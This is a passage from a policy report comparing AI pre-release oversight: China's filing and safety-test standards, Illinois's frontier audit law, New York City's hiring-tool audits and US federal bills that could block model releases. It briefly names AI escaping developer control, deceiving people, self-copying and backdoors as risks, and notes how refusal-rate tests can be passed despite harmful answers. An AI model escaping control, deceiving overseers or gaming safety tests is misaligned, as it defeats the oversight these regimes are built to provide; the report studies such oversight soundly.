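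| Each source of training data, before collection and again before use | No fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

The company has to run the first check once with human reviewers, once with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and once with a classifier trained to recognise the risks. It should update the question banks every month and the keywords every week.

The third row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every awkward question. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model therefore has to answer some political questions, and the list of risks limits what its answers may contain.

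An average score can hide a serious failure. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a model that gave harmful answers to all 50 and safe answers to the rest would still score 97.5%. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on that subject out of 500, so the same model would refuse 96% of the questions in that bank and would usually pass that test too. Official testers might still notice the problem.

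The tests also reveal little about dangerous capabilities. The 2024 standard covers them in one sentence, which tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It sets no test for any of these. A refusal rate doesn't measure what a model can do, and a 95% refusal rate would be a weak safeguard against a determined criminal. If a model complies with 5% of forbidden requests, someone who tries 20 has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the attempts are independent.

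A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the thresholds but moves most of them into an appendix "for reference". Its main text sets only the 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources. The standard also adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and rules for models that run on a user's own device. It omits the 2024 document's sentence about malware and weapons.

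The new standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. It does not require fresh questions for the second test, so a better score may show only that the model has learned the questions. After an important update, the company has to arrange another safety assessment, but it can do this in-house, and the standard does not define "important". In September and October 2026 the CAC reported a change to the filing of only one service, so most updates probably never go back to the regulator.

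Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated *Cybersecurity Technology*, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in its AI industry.

### The record so far

By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. It accepted another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245, including 133 accepted in September and October. Local offices had also registered 955 apps that call an approved model.

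This is good evidence that a state can operate a pre-launch registration system for AI on a large scale. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to riskier models. The faster pace since then might reflect more staff and better-prepared applicants, or lighter checks, and the published totals are consistent with either.

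China has also remained one of the two leading countries in AI, so the registration requirement has evidently not severely held back its developers. But nobody knows how they would have done without it, and they have ways to limit the delay. Bit Wise suggests that some might focus on business customers or launch abroad while they wait.

The public learns very little from this testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, and not every model reviewed would have needed a filing. But a hospital choosing between two approved models would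 learn from the public list only that both had been accepted.

The Cybersecurity Law is one of the laws under which the Interim Measures impose penalties. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added provisions on AI and broadened enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*. Rules on human-like companions followed in July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The filings the CAC accepted in September and October included one such service.

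*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models, to address risks including data leaks and false answers. In September the regulator drew attention to the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). Officials already have the power to make companies wait for the results if they add tests for such dangers to the filing procedure, but they would still need better tests, and deeper access to the models than a chat account provides.

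### Approval as a means of control

Some opponents of pre-market approval in other countries treat China as a warning. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to a reported White House plan to review models before release. Loesel argues that the Chinese registry began as a light duty after launch and became a licence, and that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. In Loesel's view, the government might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

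The Chinese record supports part of this argument, because the procedure became much stricter without a new law. But the political criteria were there from the start. Article 4 of the Interim Measures already required services to uphold core socialist values, and the Chinese state had controlled online speech long before chatbots existed. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in July that Chinese models continued to reflect political and ideological restrictions. China shows how well a gate can serve a government that already wants to control speech, but it does not show that a safety gate turns into censorship.

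Defenders of mandatory approval before release can reply that the danger depends on the criteria for refusal and on who may appeal. A law could list the risks that justify a refusal, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and rule out political opinions as a ground. It could also require written reasons and let the developer challenge them before an independent court. The Interim Measures contain none of these protections. General Chinese administrative law may offer some remedy, but a company still waiting for a decision has no refusal to challenge.

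This reply is persuasive about open censorship but less so about quiet pressure. If an official hinted that a few answers about the president were holding up Larkfield's approval, the company might change them rather than spend a year in court. A deadline would help, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counted as approval, as it did under the American drug law of 1938, an overworked regulator could let a dangerous model through. If it counted as refusal, officials could still block a model without giving a reason, unless the developer could challenge the delay itself in court. US lawmakers face the same choice in the bills before Congress that would let a government body block a model.

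## Illinois: a yearly outside audit required by law

Illinois requires an outside audit, which China's procedure does not, but gives no official the power to block a model's release. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

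The Act does not require AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, though some early coverage suggested it did. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reported that the law forces the largest companies to do this for their most powerful systems.

### Which developers need an audit

The audit rule applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

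Larkfield's current model, at 3 × 10^25 operations, is well below the Illinois threshold. Illinois has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate smaller models, so a developer with efficient methods could match the audited companies' models without ever needing an audit. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could do the same. However, any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

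The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. From then on, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### What the auditor checks

From 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's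 control. The definition does not cover emotional dependence or bad medical advice.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased weights and its review of safeguards before a release. But the company sets the thresholds itself, so Larkfield could set a high one, follow its own procedure and receive a clean audit for a model that a stricter company would have held back.

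The statute limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The frameworks section also covers transparency reports and false statements about risk, but the deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would read Larkfield's plan for handling an incident but would not have to check whether Larkfield reported its last incident to the state on time.

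Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system, and may keep the same one indefinitely.

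The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in Larkfield would surely count, but an auditor that also sold consulting to Larkfield, or earned half its income from Larkfield's audits, might argue that it had none. Under the rule on fees, Larkfield cannot offer a bonus for a good report, but it could still switch auditors after a bad one.

The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Most of these limits are a fair way to protect trade secrets, but strict limits on notes would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's reasoning later. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so auditors who want to do either should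 probably include it in their contracts.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

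Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

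Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. A company that skips the audit, makes false statements or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas an EU fine can reach 3% or more. There is no separate penalty for a bad audit report, but the Attorney General could use it as evidence that the company broke its framework.

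### What Larkfield could release between audits

Suppose Larkfield grows. It earns $800 million in 2027, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and hires its first auditor at the end of March 2028. Its next year or so might look like this:

| Date | What happens at Larkfield | What Illinois requires |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2028 | The first audit report arrives | Publication of a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
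| 4 September 2028 | It releases a new model | A transparency report, published by the time of release |
| November 2028 | It lets the model operate users' computers | A new transparency report, if this makes the model "substantially modified" |
| January 2029 | It weakens a safeguard in its framework | Publication of the change and the reason within 30 days |
| February 2029 | It replaces the September model with a newer one | Another transparency report |
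| 30 June 2029 | The second audit report arrives | Publication within 30 days |

If Larkfield skipped one of its own cyberattack tests in September, the second auditor might discover this in the spring. The public could learn about it at the end of July, almost eleven months after the release and five months after Larkfield withdrew the model.

The transparency report reaches the public earlier and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Larkfield could truthfully report that no outside evaluators took part. No official has to read the report before the launch, but the company could be penalised for a materially false statement in it.

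A company can set itself legally binding conditions for release. If Larkfield commits in its framework not to release a model that can break into corporate networks until certain safeguards work, releasing it earlier breaks the law. But Larkfield may change the framework whenever it likes. It could drop the commitment one day, release the model the next, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. An auditor who later read the records of that decision would have plenty to criticise, and that prospect will probably restrain some managers.

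The Act's only condition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois is that, from 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and filing it involves no examination of the developer's models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

An annual audit still suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance. But Illinois does not require the narrower check that Brundage and colleagues propose for each release.

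### What Illinois added to the California and New York laws

Most of SB 315 comes from two earlier laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template.

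The earlier California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Neither earlier law requires an outside audit. A developer only has to describe its own policy for using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

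*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Checking is the harder part to arrange, because a state office that receives a company's framework cannot tell from the document whether staff follow it. OpenAI's test accident in July 2026 also exposed a gap in California's incident reporting. The Illinois law sends an outside auditor into the company to compare the framework with what staff do, which is an improvement even though companies don't have to pass the audit before releasing a model.

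Developers outside Illinois will be affected too, because anyone can read the published reports. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if that law requires equivalent audits. Congress could still override state AI laws altogether.

### Where the auditors would come from

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience or may be too close to the developers. Illinois does not license auditors, keep a list of them or inspect their work.

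California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, methods and independence, and set up procedures for suspending any that misbehave. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. The law does not require the agency to decide how safe a model must be.

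No developer has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version gave developers a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The final rule seems better while nobody can reliably certify a model as safe, because the presumption would have made a lenient auditor's certificate very valuable. However, it leaves little demand for audits under the scheme.

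AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) is more specific about independence than the Illinois Act. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and a firm may not assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past 12 months. Reports must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their own profession's standards. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client within a year of finishing, but the final law dropped this, so an auditor could start negotiating a job with Larkfield as soon as the audit ends.

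Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California measures, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

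Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register. The register also seems to cover only audits under California law. The first Illinois audits will therefore depend on the developers' own judgement of who is competent.

### The hiring audits in New York City

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, gives some idea of what can happen to an audit mandate in practice. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

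The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. This law is stricter than SB 315 on timing, because the audit has to come before use. But no result counts as a failure, so the law doesn't stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool.

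For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or thinks its tool is exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse ratios decided that the law did not apply to them.

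The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relied on complaints and had received only two, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

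SB 315 avoids the worst uncertainty about who is covered. Its thresholds are numerical, few companies will meet them, and the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. If Larkfield is on the list and has published no audit, anyone can see that it may not be complying. A developer could still understate its computing power, but it would have to lie about a fact, whereas an employer in New York City only had to interpret a vague phrase in its own favor.

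Illinois also has better sources of information than complaints from job applicants, who rarely know what software rejected them. Its law protects employees who report violations and lets them use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. Developers' fees pay for the emergency management agency's work under the Act. The possible $1 million penalty is far larger than New York City's, which starts at up to $500.

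Like Local Law 144, the Illinois law is weakened by the discretion it leaves to companies. Larkfield cannot easily decide that the law doesn't apply to it, but it can decide what its own framework requires. No audit result would automatically keep a model off the market. State enforcers will normally receive the audit report after the developer has redacted it, so they may repeat the city's mistake of relying on what companies choose to show them. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment giving the Attorney General the full report every year. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so the state could read them without having to release them.

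## Federal bills in the United States that could block a release

Members of Congress have proposed several ways for the federal government to stop an AI model. None had become law by 6 December 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model, when, and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Grounds |
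|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | No official has to decide, because the bill itself bars release | Before release | The developer has not taken part in federal testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Department of Homeland Security | When an emergency arises | Certain emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | At any time, including during development | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
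| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Before or after release | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Before release, or in an emergency | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | The developer does not have approval |

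The Kill Switch Act has the least to do with audits. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers could not use such a switch on copies that others run from downloaded weights.

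### Federal testing without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over source code, training data, model weights or anything else the programme needed. Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing the weights would count as a release.

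The department would test each system with attacks at least as strong as those it expected from real criminals, and give the developer a formal report. But the bill does not say what result would count as failure. If the testers found that Larkfield's model could help someone make a biological weapon, Larkfield could still release it the next day. Officials might delay a release by asking for more material, but that would be an odd use of a power meant for gathering evidence.

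Under the bill, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. Running the programme first makes sense if nobody yet knows what tests a model should have to pass, but it leaves the public exposed in the meantime.

### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent legal basis (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

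The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Outside checks would depend on the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
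|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with two improvements. Auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so Larkfield could no longer pass by following an almost empty policy.

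A licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. A model that would bring $3 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $1 billion. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the model would fail. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by that much about the probability of an event that has never happened. The test also lets a company count its customers' benefits against harm to people who never used the model.

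The assessor would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see it first and press for changes. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to submit a supplement. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial change to a model.

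None of this would make a developer delay a release. Suppose a very large developer receives a critical report on 1 September and plans a launch for 4 September. It has until 15 September to tell the assessor what it will do, and the assessor then has a week to say whether that is enough. The department might not receive the developer's full response until 1 October, when the model has been on sale for nearly four weeks. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond, but not one that rejects the assessor's advice in its response. The department's regulations might, however, require some repairs.

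Only an emergency order could stop the launch. If the assessor found that inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A final order would have to include the facts and reasons behind it and the conditions for ending it. By default, it would also cover versions of the model made by further training.

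However, the word "imminent" excludes many risks. A model with weak safeguards and worrying capabilities in biology might fail its assessment without posing a risk that the Secretary could call present or impending.

### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

Congress received two stronger proposals in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

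Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the bills that would clearly require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Private verification organisations would check the model, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer would have to wait for the result. Of the bills, the MONITOR Act is the closest in form to American drug approval since 1962. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

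The SAFE AI Act draft comes from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities, which would affect some models long before they were ready for sale.

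Evaluators inside Larkfield could follow a model throughout its training, so they would know about the failed test in March and the engineer who objected in April. They might finish most of their work before Larkfield's eight weeks began. An examiner who arrived at the end would have to rely on whatever records Larkfield had kept. Dario Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators has the same advantage, but the SAFE evaluators would work for a government that could act on their findings.

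The SAFE draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, those measures would not have applied until about June 2028, five months after Illinois's audit duty begins. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to write the standards and hire the evaluators.

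### Private auditors or government examiners

Private organisations and the government would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists. Private organisations can usually pay more and hire faster, and the FRONTIER Act would let them subcontract parts of an assessment to experts in fields such as biology. The Act's duty to have an assessment would start only a year after the department first licenses an organisation that has room for another client. If no organisation qualified, the largest developers could go on releasing models without an assessment. Under the MONITOR Act, a shortage of assessors would instead delay releases. Demand is already growing, because a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

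Private auditors have a commercial reason to please developers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick, and proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed organisations to prove their independence from the AI industry, but developers would still choose among them. The bill therefore lacks random assignment, which was central to the Gujarat reform. It does give the organisations a strong incentive to be honest, because one would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

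Government examiners don't need Larkfield's business, but they answer to politicians. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally. Such an arrangement could speed up the response to a dangerous model, but it could also let a president's staff favour one company or punish another. Critics of approval see the same danger in the Chinese system. Lilian Edwards's warning about cultural capture would also apply to government evaluators who work inside a company.

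The government is better placed than private firms to run some tests. Judging whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, for example, may require classified knowledge, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing. But the bill would also let one department collect the weights of every advanced American model, making it an attractive target for thieves. Testing on the developers' own premises, as the SAFE draft seems to intend, would reduce that risk.

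The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed private assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than American civil courts normally use. Under these rules, the French patients who won damages from TÜV Rheinland over breast implants would probably have lost, because the court faulted TÜV for missing warning signs rather than for deliberate wrongdoing.

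Without some protection from liability, few organisations would agree to be assessors and risk a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill gives them more protection than they need. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance, would keep assessors in business and still make them pay for carelessness.

The most promising approach seems to be the MONITOR Act's, in which private experts examine the model and a public official decides. It uses scarce staff well and keeps an official accountable for the decision. It would work better if the official also chose the assessor.

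### How much of an audit the public would see

In September civil society groups asked the Senate for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of advanced models. In their letter, published on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Developers have a fair reason to resist full publication, because a report that explains how testers got past a safety filter would also help criminals do it.

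Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days of receiving it. They could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and their own "risk-prevention mechanisms". Federal officials could see the full report on request, and they and participating state attorneys general could ask the department to review a redaction that seemed too broad. Members of the public could not request a review, and the bill would exempt the assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests.

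A safety assessment is largely about risk-prevention mechanisms, so a developer could try to justify redacting most of it. The rules for the yearly audits are looser still, because redactions don't have to be reasonably necessary and there is no procedure for challenging them. The rules are also confusing, because one clause gives the department access to the redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

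The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would guarantee the public even less information. The developer would receive the formal test report, and Congress would receive recommendations based on the results, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the findings on a particular model.

Much of an audit could be public without helping an attacker. Larkfield's customers could learn the auditor's conclusion, which version of the model it examined, how much time it had and what Larkfield refused to show the auditor. The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to describe limits on their access, but it does not stop the developer from redacting that description. A short list of facts that a developer may never redact would fix this.

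### Supporters and opponents

The signatories of the civil society letter, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, want mandatory independent audits, binding safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft comes closest to their position on standards, but officials would do the testing instead of independent auditors. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, says companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

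State law has been the most persistent source of conflict. The June draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states. A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with another override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

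AI companies have supported various federal controls. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Developers could pay registered evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, a term the draft defines much as the Illinois law does.

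*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order. This would protect companies from officials who want to punish them for their politics, but combined with the need to show imminent danger, it could make it very hard to stop a model in time. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates. The bill could keep judicial review without the delay by letting a short emergency order take effect at once and requiring a court hearing within days.

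The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Free-market critics such as Loesel oppose giving any government a veto. Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

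### Would a gate protect the largest companies?

Some people are suspicious of leading developers' support for an approval process, because it would take money and time that those companies can spare more easily than their competitors. Leading developers also have the staff to help write the standards, and could favour tests that suit their own methods.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that it exempts small firms. Representative Scott Franklin says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, not start-ups, according to Capitol Releases. The thresholds support this claim. A developer that barely qualified as large would spend about $333 million a year on AI. An audit costing $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for moderate assurance, would be 0.3% of that.

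Waiting for approval would hurt a developer more than the audit fee. If the same developer had to wait eight weeks, it would spend about another $50 million before its new model earned anything. A large company with several models already on sale could easily absorb that, but a young company with one product might lose its customers to the larger one. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it doesn't make developers wait. A law that did require approval could shorten the wait by setting firm deadlines and having examiners start while the model is still being trained.

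Exemptions for small firms also create a safety problem, because a firm's revenue does not determine how dangerous its model is. The larger Larkfield of 2028, with revenue of $800 million, would probably need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act but not an assessment of whether its precautions were adequate. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, because that power covers every developer above the computing threshold, but there would be no licensed assessor to warn of a danger. The department could raise the bill's thresholds as technology changes but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

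## Voluntary government testing and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

No American law in force requires developers to submit models for government testing, but the leading developers do so by agreement. CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testing bodies, can examine a model before release and tell the developer what they found, but neither can stop the release. A developer can choose to limit a release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. That summer the US government began to influence who could use new models, although it still called its reviews voluntary.

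### What the government testers receive and publish

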